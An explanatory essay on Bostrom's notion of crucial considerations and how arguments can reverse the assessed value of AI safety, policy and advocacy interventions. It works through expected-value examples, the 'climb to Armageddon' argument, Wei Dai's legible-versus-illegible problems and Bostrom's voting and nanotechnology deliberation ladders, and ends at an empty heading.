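# Crucial considerations that reverse the value of AI interventions

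## What a crucial consideration is and where the idea came from

A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about how to direct one's efforts, rather than just adjust it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its main users are people who try to do good on a very large scale, including those who work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In the most drastic cases, an intervention that looked helpful turns out to be harmful, or the other way round.

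Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explained the idea with a hiker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a heavy supply of water. The hiker has been fine-tuning the plan by making the bearing more exact and working out how much water to pour away without running out before the destination. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing in any direction. The careful work on the bearing is now worthless because all of it relied on the needle.

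In the same talk Bostrom repeated two informal definitions that he had tried earlier. On one of them, a crucial consideration is a consideration that would, if people took it into account, overturn the conclusions they would otherwise reach about how to direct their efforts. On the other, it is an idea or argument that might plausibly reveal the need for a major change of direction or priority, and not just a small course correction. The second wording is looser, since it lets an idea in before anyone has settled whether the idea is right. (The slides have "plausibly". The transcript has "possibly", which would let in a good deal more.)

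Bostrom also gave a stricter version for utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being. For them, a crucial consideration is one that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". The standard of evaluation stays fixed, but the value of a plan for meeting it changes. He kept the informal versions for wider use because a crucial consideration might call utilitarianism itself into question.

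### Expected value, subgoals and sign

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity is considering a project with a 70 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5.

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that someone pursues because they think it serves a final one. People with very large final aims can hardly do without subgoals, and Bostrom explained why by way of chess. A perfect player would follow every line of play to the end of the game, but the number of lines grows exponentially, so a chess program calculates perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores the position it has reached with a rough formula:

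value of the position ≈ (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × control of the centre) + …

The terms stand in for winning, and the weights c₁, c₂ and so on come from long experience of which positions tend to win. Economists similarly score a policy by its effects on output, employment, equality and the environment. For a utilitarian who cares about the whole future, Bostrom proposed a stand-in he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved). He called it a rule of thumb at best. It is still too remote to act on, so he broke it down further into wisdom, international coordination and the order in which technologies arrive. In these terms, a crucial consideration is a reason to think that one of the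 weights in the formula is badly wrong or has the wrong sign.

Bostrom used "sign" to mean whether we want more or less of a quantity, leaving aside how much anyone could change it. He was looking for "signposts", quantities that are easy to recognise from a distance and whose sign is reasonably certain. These two requirements tend to conflict. We certainly want more expected value, but it gives no guidance because nobody can tell by looking whether a particular action raises it. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to see and raise, but nobody has a strong reason to think that more is better.

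Bostrom's slides list twelve tentative signposts, from computer hardware and the pace of AI to international peace. He wanted more of five and less of three, and marked two others "less" with a question mark. The last two, economic growth and the prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes, got only a question mark. Most people would call both good without stopping to think, but Bostrom was unsure whether he would want more of them even if they took no resources to achieve.

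An intervention has a positive sign if it does more good than harm and a negative sign if it does more harm than good. When an intervention works through a subgoal, its sign depends on whether it advances the subgoal and whether advancing the subgoal is good. A mistake about one of these makes the assessed sign wrong, while mistakes about both cancel out and give the right sign for the wrong reasons. A sign reversal is a change in an intervention's assessed sign, and a reversal argument is an argument that an intervention's sign is the opposite of what it seemed.

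### A smaller number, a minus sign, or no number at all

People use "crucial consideration" for discoveries that have quite different consequences, and the charity's project can show how they differ.

Suppose the charity learns that success would do 4 units of good instead of 10. The expected value falls from 5.5 to 1.3. The project is still better than nothing, but a rival project worth 3 is now better, and the charity should probably fund that instead. The discovery changes the size of the project's expected value but not its sign. It can still count as crucial under Bostrom's wording, which mentions a change of priority as well as of direction, but it doesn't imply that the project was a mistake in itself.

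If instead the benefit is as large as the charity thought, but failure would do 30 units of harm rather than 5, the expected value changes sign, to 7 − 9, or −2. Cancelling the project is then better than carrying it out, even if the money has no other use, and working harder at it makes matters worse.

Or suppose the charity finds that it had no basis for its figure of 70 per cent, and that anything between 20 and 90 per cent would be just as easy to defend. With the original stakes, the expected value could then lie anywhere from −2 to 8.5, and the charity has no reason to favour any value in that range over the others. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has better consequences overall. Cluelessness is not in itself a reason to stop the project or to continue it.

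Bostrom's compass analogy, taken literally, illustrates cluelessness. A hiker who finds that the compass has a loose magnet has no reason to turn round, because the destination might still lie straight ahead. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom for many years, gives a better picture of a sign reversal. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) illustrates crucial considerations with someone who realises that they have been holding the map upside down, and so knows to walk the other way. An argument that shows only that the old reasons were unreliable does not support reversing course, but the two cases are easy to confuse because both begin with the discovery that the old reasons have failed.

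A questioner on the EA Forum, an online discussion board for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, proposed a strict test for a clear reversal. The test came up in an exchange with the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni titled *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?* It requires that a person's estimates of a project's value fall in a narrow range both before and after they meet the new argument, and that the two ranges are centred on opposite sides of zero. The questioner doubted that early efforts to raise awareness of the risks of AI would pass, guessing that most people involved had estimates that straddled zero from the start. That is only a guess, and the test is stricter than ordinary usage. It is still useful, because someone who was never confident that a project was good has changed their mind less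 than the word "reversal" suggests.

Bostrom also defines a crucial consideration component, which is an argument, idea or piece of data that is not crucial on its own but has a substantial chance of playing a central part in a crucial consideration when combined with others. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions, as in his examples of whether to vote and whether to fund nanotechnology.

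### The history of the term

This style of reasoning is older than its name. Bostrom said it first came up over nanotechnology, and he traced parts of it to chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler set out the prospect of building things molecule by molecule. That chapter, "Strategies and Survival", directly follows one on dangers called "Engines of Destruction". According to a review of the book by Foresight International, Drexler argued that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition drive development forward, and that a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely. Since nobody can slow the pace, he concluded, people should cultivate the foresight to steer it. Taking competition into account thus led him away from the obvious response to a dangerous technology, which is to hold it back.

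In May 2006 Bostrom published *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions*, a précis on the ethics of nanotechnology. The paper asks whether the growing research on the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies would influence policy at all and, if so, for better or for worse, though it does not use the phrase "crucial consideration". Bostrom thought it was too early to tell. He suggested testing such work against history by asking how an ethicist would have fared when farming or printing was invented. The printing press helped to spread literacy, but centuries later, after many improvements, it was also used to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*.

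The phrase itself appears the following year. Bostrom (2007), in the book chapter *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, examined why it is so hard to assess a technological revolution in its early stages. The EA Forum's entry *Crucial consideration* traces the concept to page 149 of that chapter and quotes the passage. In it, Bostrom imagines that we are overlooking a crucial consideration that would show our guiding beliefs and our struggles to have been "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction. Orthogonal effort makes no progress toward a goal, and "or worse" covers effort that moves us away from it, so the idea included the possibility of a sign reversal from the start. The entry's edit history shows that it once credited Bostrom's 2014 talk, until an editor moved the origin back to 2007. Someone may yet find an earlier use, although the 2006 précis covers much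 of the same ground without the phrase.

By then Bostrom could pursue the idea at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research group he founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. Its first funding came from the computing entrepreneur James Martin and was enough for a few people for three years (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*), but the institute lasted nineteen years. Drexler joined in 2011. According to Sandberg, crucial considerations became a guiding concept of what the institute called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term prospects, and much of the work in that area was an attempt to discover new ones. In 2016 the institute rewrote the mission statement on its website around the term.

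Bostrom gave the fullest account in the talk with the hiker, on 9 July 2014 at a conference on effective altruism at All Souls College, Oxford. His book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, brought the idea to a much larger audience and tied it to AI. The book had begun in 2009 as a general study of existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises its closing chapter in *Superintelligence 29*. In that chapter, Bostrom recommends searching for crucial considerations as a form of strategic analysis, one of the few activities that look worthwhile across many scenarios and moral views. As an example, he says such a consideration might reverse the sign of an important intervention. One participant in the group argued that if crucial considerations run against the answers people feel surest of, then people should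 seek out dissent on those answers, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without giving time to crackpots.

The term first appeared in 2007, but Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* credits the 2014 talk with bringing it into effective altruists' vocabulary. It also connects the term to the value of information, the idea that research is worth most where its result could change the most decisions. Finding crucial considerations became one of the aims of global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good. EA Forum posts under the heading, which run into 2026, apply the term to nuclear winter, wild animals and mosquito nets as well as to AI.

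The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, but its vocabulary is still in use. In its closing statement, the institute described growing administrative trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

### What counts as an AI intervention

In this report, an AI intervention is anything a person or organisation does to change how AI development turns out. The most familiar kind is safety research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. Interventions also include policy, such as laws, export controls and treaties, and advocacy, such as campaigns, open letters and other attempts to change public or expert opinion. Companies intervene too when they promise to test a model before release or to pause development under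 stated conditions. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses "governance" in a similarly broad sense that includes firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as states.

Whether any of these does good or harm depends on what would have happened without it. Grace's summary of *Superintelligence* applies this point to research, arguing that a discovery mostly makes knowledge available earlier, because somebody else would have found it eventually. The date hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it may matter a great deal for a question about AI safety. The value of getting a result a year sooner, whether good or bad, comes from what people do with that year.

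## How a single argument can turn a benefit into a harm

An assessor can misjudge whether an intervention helps or harms by missing a large side effect, by misjudging what other people would have done, or by pursuing a subgoal that doesn't serve the final aim. The conclusion can also reverse without anyone finding such a mistake, if the benefit turns out to be smaller than the known harms.

### Four routes to a sign reversal

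The simplest case is an overlooked side effect that is larger than the intended effect. Suppose a research programme makes AI systems easier to control and so cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 9.5. Then someone notices that the results have made companies confident enough to deploy a powerful system a year early, before other protections are ready, and that this adds 0.8 points to the risk. The original estimate of 0.5 was right, but the programme as a whole raises the risk by 0.3 points, to 10.3 per cent.

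Earlier deployment can do harm in a fairly specific way. Researchers use today's AI systems to study how to make later ones safe, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have each generation for only half as long. Putting real numbers on this is another matter. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe as a monthly hazard, the chance that it happens this month if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. With a model like this one could work out both the 0.5 and the 0.8, given how far a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Nobody has measured that. (Reversals inside individual AI models are easier to measure, and experimenters have measured some.)

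An assessor can also be right about an intervention's direct effects but wrong about how other people will respond to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. Both can add safety to the product, at a cost that rises with the square of what they add, and they share revenue that grows with the product's final safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of final safety brings in 4, split evenly, and that each party's cost equals the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, the product reaches 2, and the developer earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 1.6, the developer can add nothing, leave the specialist to do all the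 work, and earn 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. The specialist still makes a small profit, so the product goes ahead with a safety of 1.6 instead of 2.

The regulator wrongly assumed that the developer would carry on as before. Laufer and colleagues find this effect across a wide range of settings, but they also find that suitable standards for both the developer and the specialist can make the product safer and leave both parties better off. Their result is therefore evidence against weak rules on the specialist alone, not against regulation in general.

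Assuming that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway is just as risky. Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers, and later defended the work against the charge that it had mainly sped up AI. One of his arguments, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, was that RLHF mattered little commercially because simpler methods worked nearly as well. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, quotes this as an example of the dangerous argument that pushing AI capabilities does little harm if others are about to do it. Conjecture thinks the harm is much larger than it looks. Whichever side is right about RLHF, the assumption shrinks the benefits of early work as well as the harms. It can change whether the work is good or bad overall only if it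 shrinks one more than the other, for example if rivals would have found the commercial uses but not the safety lessons.

An intervention can also do harm by achieving its subgoal. Simon Goldstein and the philosopher Kirk-Giannini argued that building AI as "language agents" would make humans less likely to lose control of it, and they explicitly set aside the danger from malicious users. Yum replied in 2024 that there is a broader conflict between reducing alignment risk (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and reducing misuse risk. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants a weapon. If the final aim is fewer catastrophes of any kind, better control could work against it, and in that case more successful research would do more harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns. Whether better control does more harm than good depends on the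 relative size of the two risks, which we can't infer from the conflict alone.

The remaining route requires no new harm. Suppose a team's work is worth 5 units, but taking it on draws staff and money away from other work worth 4. The net gain is 1. If a closer look shows that the team's work is worth only 3, that gain becomes a net loss of 1. The team's work is still useful in itself, but the other work would have gone ahead if the team had done nothing, so its loss is an effect of the team's decision. In a conversation excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky, a former grant-maker in AI safety, mentions a similar case in which alignment research draws people away from an approach that would have worked.

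### When the sign is fragile

A small change in an intervention's benefit or harm can reverse the sign of its net effect when the two are close in size. If the benefit B exceeds the harm H, the net effect becomes negative once the benefit falls by more than (B − H)/B. For a benefit of 5 and a harm of 4, that threshold is 20 per cent. If the harm were only 0.5, it would be 90 per cent. The sign is even less certain when the estimate of the harm may also be wrong. If both figures in the first example could be off by 20 per cent in either direction, the net effect could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.8.

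This applies equally to the person arguing that an intervention is harmful. In the research programme example, the net loss disappears if the added risk is 0.5 points rather than 0.8. Someone who had been too confident that the programme was good would repeat the mistake by becoming confident that it was harmful.

People do try to estimate gross effects. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one participant guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, one to four weeks closer. That is a fourfold range for one effect of one product. Judging whether the release was good or bad overall would also require estimating how much risk each lost week adds, and estimating the benefits in the same units.

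### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) that many safety measures have a side effect that makes AI more dangerous. They assume that the risk from AI is real and that a serious failure is coming.

They compare the situation to watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and get her higher but would not save her from falling in the end. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to hand her the chalk. The general argument has four premises, given here in the version about AI:

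1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. (The authors suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

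Let X be the power of AI at its first failure. By premise 1, this failure will happen whatever anyone does, so X always has a value. By premise 3, the expected value of X is higher with the safety measure than without it. By premise 2, a higher expected X means a worse expected outcome, so by premise 4 we should not take the measure.

The second premise assumes more than it seems to. As a footnote in the paper specifies, ranking actions by the expected height of the fall must give the same order as ranking them by expected badness. These rankings can differ. Suppose the damage equals the square of AI's power when it fails. Without a certain measure, AI fails at power 1 or power 9 with equal chances, and with the measure it always fails at power 6. The measure raises expected power from 5 to 6 but lowers expected damage from 41 to 36, because it rules out the worst case. The argument therefore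 doesn't apply to such a measure.

The objection doesn't apply to every kind of safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't help burglars become more skilled. The objection also doesn't apply to developing antivirals against an AI-made infection, unless that work encourages faster progress toward more powerful systems.

They consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer isn't enough, because according to the argument that only postpones the next disaster and makes it bigger. The chance of failure has to fall faster than the damage grows. Suppose failure is certain without a measure and does damage of 10, while with the measure it would do damage of 15. The measure is then worth having if it brings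 the chance of failure below two thirds, since two thirds of 15 is 10. If the potential damage has no upper limit, the chance of failure has to keep falling toward zero.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that powerful AI can be kept safe. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard depends on fallible bottlenecks, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, which can realistically be only so reliable. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that near-perfect safety needs very fine control, whereas almost any random use of great power does damage. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", is that even if more powerful AI improves safety as quickly as it increases danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this first happens, the worse it will be.

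These are good reasons to expect some failure eventually if AI grows in power without limit, but weaker reasons to reject any particular measure. A measure's value depends on how much it lowers the chance of failure during the period people can influence.

Mitigators accept that the climber will fall and propose putting cushions underneath her. The paper argues that mitigation has to pass through the same bottlenecks and that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. Mitigation could even backfire by delaying some failures until AI is more powerful. But the paper concedes that fixing handles to the rock face "could be a great idea". The climber will get higher with handles, but she can also grab one as she falls, so the higher climb may be safer. A good deal of safety research might be more like handles than chalk. For instance, tools for detecting a misbehaving AI system may both encourage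 companies to build stronger systems and help people stop one early.

Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack then falls on the town and is much larger. Cappelen and colleagues class holism as a challenge to the comparison premise. The example seems to undermine the second premise instead, because the size of the first disaster no longer reflects how bad things are overall.

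They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that a small early disaster might make a larger one less likely. They add that apparent safety could attract funding and so bring the final disaster forward, though they agree that the case is complicated. Their answer makes clear that the climbing story assumes an early failure stops the activity, as broken bones stop a climber. AI companies might carry on after a failure that kills 10,000 people, and those deaths would then add to whatever happens later. The argument is therefore strongest where an early failure would lead people to halt or slow development, and much weaker where it would not.

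Readers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, raised two further points about the paper. One objected that it had overlooked the safety measure some of the most worried people want, which is to stop building more powerful systems. The comparison premise does not hold for a halt, because a halt keeps the climber near the ground. The paper does mention bans on some AI research as a possible implication. Another reader, who had proposed alignment methods, conceded that those methods were vulnerable to the criticism, but noted that people seemed to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If the climber will go up even without chalk, withholding it does little to lower the height of the fall.

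### Problems that leaders can see and problems they can't

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, reaches a similar conclusion about part of safety research without assuming that failure is certain. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy one, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment before it is solved.

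Dai argues from this that solving legible problems has low or even negative expected value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. Each solution removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, and those don't delay deployment themselves. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback, and he thinks making one legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution. Dai says he had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

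The post gave no examples of illegible problems, and many readers asked for some. Dai answered that if he named a problem most people can't see, most of them would dismiss it. As examples of legible problems, he mentioned models that help terrorists or express a wish to cause human extinction. His later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

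In a formal model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the companies race indefinitely when the risk is low and do not race when it is high. A safety advance that lowers the risk might therefore start a race. This supports Dai's claim that people respond to greater safety by going faster, but not his further claim that the response can outweigh the benefit.

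Dai's argument also depends on leaders delaying deployment while visible problems remain unsolved, and several commenters doubted that they do. One called this the "halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders deploy despite problems that everyone can see, solving those problems doesn't bring deployment forward and is simply useful. Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible" is replaced with "likely to gate deployment". That change keeps the logic sound, but the argument then applies to fewer problems, perhaps very few. If several of these are holding up a release, solving one changes the release date only if it would otherwise have been the last one solved.

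Carlsmith's own case shows why it matters whether leaving a problem unsolved would delay AI. One commenter took his work to concern the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that the company would slow down because the document was poor. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, dangerously capable AI would arrive at the same time but with a worse document. On this account, the problem is legible, but leaving it unsolved wouldn't delay AI, so working on it is beneficial.

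The same commenter objected that problems often become easier to solve as they become easier to see. Researchers can run experiments on a failure that shows up in existing systems, so the years just before AI becomes dangerous may be the best time to work on it. Dai's comparison of the two kinds of work leaves out this advantage because it assumes they are equally tractable. He did anticipate a related objection, which he attributes to Christiano, that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step toward solving a less legible one. He replied by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

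Another commenter distrusted arguments that a clear improvement is bad because other people will respond to it badly, and mentioned the standard retort that "good things are good". Dai pointed out that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since nearly everyone ultimately wants AI that is both safe and capable. The commenter replied that capabilities research is different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Dai answered that even then, harm requires somebody to deploy it too early or fail to secure it. They didn't settle how far a researcher should count other people's predictable mistakes among the effects of the research, though an expected-value calculation has to include them.

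One reader argued that much of the disagreement is about which problems are legible, and to whom. Researchers who work on the practical faults of current models may agree with Dai's logic but believe that company executives can't yet see those faults. They may also expect illegible problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case it makes sense to have solutions ready.

Dai added in the comments that work on an illegible problem can start out beneficial and become harmful once someone makes that problem legible while other problems stay illegible. This can happen even if the researchers keep doing the same work. He advised people and organisations worried about existential risk to watch for that moment and try to change direction when it comes, even though careers and institutions tend to keep going the way they started.

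## Chains of arguments that keep reversing the verdict

In Dai's exchanges with his commenters, the verdict moves back and forth as people add arguments. Bostrom's 2014 talk has two much longer examples, one about voting and one about funding nanotechnology. He thought such deliberation ladders were especially likely to trouble utilitarians who take the whole future into account. The details of his examples are worth checking because they determine whether the verdict really changes at each step, though he meant only to illustrate a general pattern and didn't want his audience to argue over them.

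### Whether to vote

On Bostrom's slides the voting ladder has ten steps, followed by an eleventh that consists of three dots.

| Claim | Verdict | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. My vote helps to elect the better candidate. | Vote | I can tell who is better. |
| 2. One vote almost never decides an election, and I have better uses for my time. | Don't vote | The stakes don't make up for the long odds. |
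| 3. The result affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million justifies the trip. | Vote | Benefits to other people count, and the candidates differ a good deal. |
| 4. My vote matters only if the election is close. In that case about half the voters are wrong, so the candidates must be about equally good or voters can hardly tell them apart. | Don't vote | All voters are trying to judge the same thing, and I am no better at it than they are. |
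| 5. I judge candidates much better than most people do. | Vote | My confidence is a sign of skill. |
| 6. Nearly everyone thinks they are above average, and they are wrong as often as right. | Don't vote | I am no exception. |
| 7. Getting through the first six steps shows how shrewd I am. | Vote | Skill with arguments carries over to choosing politicians. |
| 8. In that case my time is unusually valuable. | Don't vote | I would spend the time on something important. |
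| 9. My friends will think me disloyal if I stay at home, and I will lose influence that I could have used for good. | Vote | They will find out and mind. |
| 10. Standing up for my convictions starts useful discussions, and my friends may think I'm clever. | Don't vote | They will enjoy the explanation. |

All ten steps are about just five quantities, which fit into one formula:

value of voting = p × S × (2r − 1) − c + e

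Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, S is the total benefit of having the better candidate win, and r is the chance that the voter picked that candidate. A decisive vote gains S with probability r and loses S with probability 1 − r, which gives the factor 2r − 1. c is the value of whatever else the voter would do with the time, and e is any effect on the voter's influence.

The expected value of a vote is p × S, the probability that it decides the election multiplied by the total benefit of the better candidate winning. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated p a week before the 2008 American presidential election. It was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote counted most, such as New Mexico and Virginia. An example from the American Statistical Association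 assumes that the better candidate would bring each of 300 million people the equivalent of $50, so S is $15 billion. A vote for that candidate is then worth $250 on average and $1,500 in the best-placed states. An average voter who counted only their own $50 would expect to gain less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The second step is therefore right for a purely selfish voter, but for anyone else it leaves out the benefit to other people.

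*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that a larger electorate doesn't make voting pointless. Suppose the underdog has a probability q of winning, and the probability curve for the underdog's vote share has a single peak. Over the half of the curve where the underdog wins, the average height is 2q and the highest point is at 50 per cent. The chance that n votes split evenly is therefore at least about 2q/n. If about n people each stand to gain b, the expected benefit of a vote is at least about 2q × b, which doesn't depend on n. With q at 30 per cent and b at $50, that is at least about $30 in an electorate of any size. The proof covers single-level elections whose result isn't already certain. Gelman points out that in a presidential election, the chance of a tie in California is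 far less than one divided by the number of voters there.

The steps about unreliable voters, better judgement, overconfidence and shrewdness all concern r. If going to the polling station takes $25 worth of time, voting is worthwhile for the average voter when r is above 55 per cent, and in the best-placed states when it is above about 51 per cent. Learning that you are overconfident would often lower the value of voting without changing the verdict. Voting would do harm through the choice of candidate only if r were below 50 per cent, and no step on the ladder includes that claim. The argument about close elections is weak because an even split may just mean that people have different interests.

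The remaining steps change c and e. If r is 60 per cent, a vote in the best-placed states is worth $300, so the special person in step 8 should stay at home only if they have something to do that is worth more than $300. The last two steps involve opposite predictions about how the same friends will react, and their effects on e at least partly cancel out.

### Whether to fund nanotechnology

Nanotechnology here means building things molecule by molecule, as Drexler described. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* distinguishes this from existing products such as carbon nanotubes, which people also call nanotechnology. Bostrom called it "X-Tech" in his slides because he thought the same reasoning could apply to other technologies with large benefits and dangers.

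The first argument is that we should fund the research because the technology would benefit medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. This assumes that funding brings those benefits closer and has no large side effects. The second argument is that the technology could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not fund the research. This changes the verdict only if funding makes a catastrophe more likely and the expected harm is larger than the benefits.

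The third step is that somebody will build nanotechnology anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, so we should fund it after all. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if responsible people develop it and 8 per cent if irresponsible people do. Funding then adds 5 points of risk compared with a world that never has nanotechnology, but removes 3 points compared with a world where others build it. Leaving the benefits aside, funding is safer if the chance that others would build it is above 5/8, or about 63 per cent. Bostrom thought it almost certain that they would. He based this on his technological completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Drexler had made a similar argument in 1986, warning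 that a movement to suppress research could succeed only where the people hold power, and would let a more repressive state take the lead.

The next argument is that we should not add money, because the responsible side is already ahead and more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. This assumes that the lead will last without the extra money. Drexler also thought that the democracies were ahead, but he concluded that they should keep a lead large enough to let them proceed with caution.

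The fifth step reverses the verdict again because hardly anyone is preparing. People will take the danger seriously only once a massive project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer because it starts from a lower level of technology. Suppose a project begun today would take twenty years, while one begun in ten years would take twelve. Starting now gives eight more years of preparation, even though the technology arrives two years earlier. Bostrom's slide concludes that we should "push on as hard as we can", but the argument instead supports an early start and slow progress, since extra money after the launch would shorten the project and the preparation with it.

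Bostrom then considers the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or ubiquitous surveillance might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers from them. If we have to face all of these technologies eventually, it is better for nanotechnology to come later, and we should oppose extra funding for it. For example, if superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk and nanotechnology 10 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) when nanotechnology comes first, and 80 per cent when superintelligence comes first and removes the nanotechnology risk entirely. But if opposing a grant has only a 1 per cent chance of changing the order, it raises the chance of survival by 0.08 percentage points.

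The last step is that nanotechnology researchers will dislike people who oppose their funding, and other scientists may think those people are against science. A small group has little influence over national budgets anyway, so it would do better to befriend the researchers and try to get safeguards added. Drexler likewise warned that attempts at suppression would alienate researchers who were also concerned about the dangers.

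Someone can accept this final step and still hope that nanotechnology progresses slowly, because advice against campaigning against funding doesn't imply that faster progress would be good. Some of the ladder's apparent reversals are answers to different questions, since the first step is about whether to fund the research and later ones are about whether to campaign against funding it.

### Which steps apply to AI

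The points about benefits and weapons apply to AI with little change. So does the worry about alienating researchers, which Drexler raised about nanotechnology and AI together.

He also applied the argument about a more repressive state to both technologies. In a current version, which Katja Grace described in Time in 2023, a safer laboratory that pauses may leave the future to a more reckless one. For nanotechnology, Drexler expected the leading developers to find it easy to make self-replicating machines harmless, because the machines would be neither intelligent nor designed to escape. He saw theft and abuse as the harder problem, so it mattered a great deal who was in charge. With advanced AI, even careful developers might lose control of the system. If their risk were 7.5 per cent instead of 5, with the reckless developers still at 8, building it first would be safer only if the chance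 that others would build it exceeded 94 per cent. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she asks people to consider preventing dangerous systems from being built, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are.

The argument from an existing lead depends on who is ahead and by how much, so it needs rechecking whenever either changes. The argument about late preparation, which Bostrom applied to superintelligence in his book, has lost most of its force because large AI projects are now well under way and nobody can start them any earlier.

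When applied to AI, the argument about the order of technologies can instead favour speed, because superintelligence was supposed to come first and deal with the others. Bostrom said that someone who expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon might want to try "the AI wildcard" as early as possible.

Bostrom treats more preparation as good throughout the nanotechnology ladder. AI adds a further step, because the climbing argument of Cappelen and colleagues implies that some safety work could make the eventual disaster worse.

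### Which steps reverse the total

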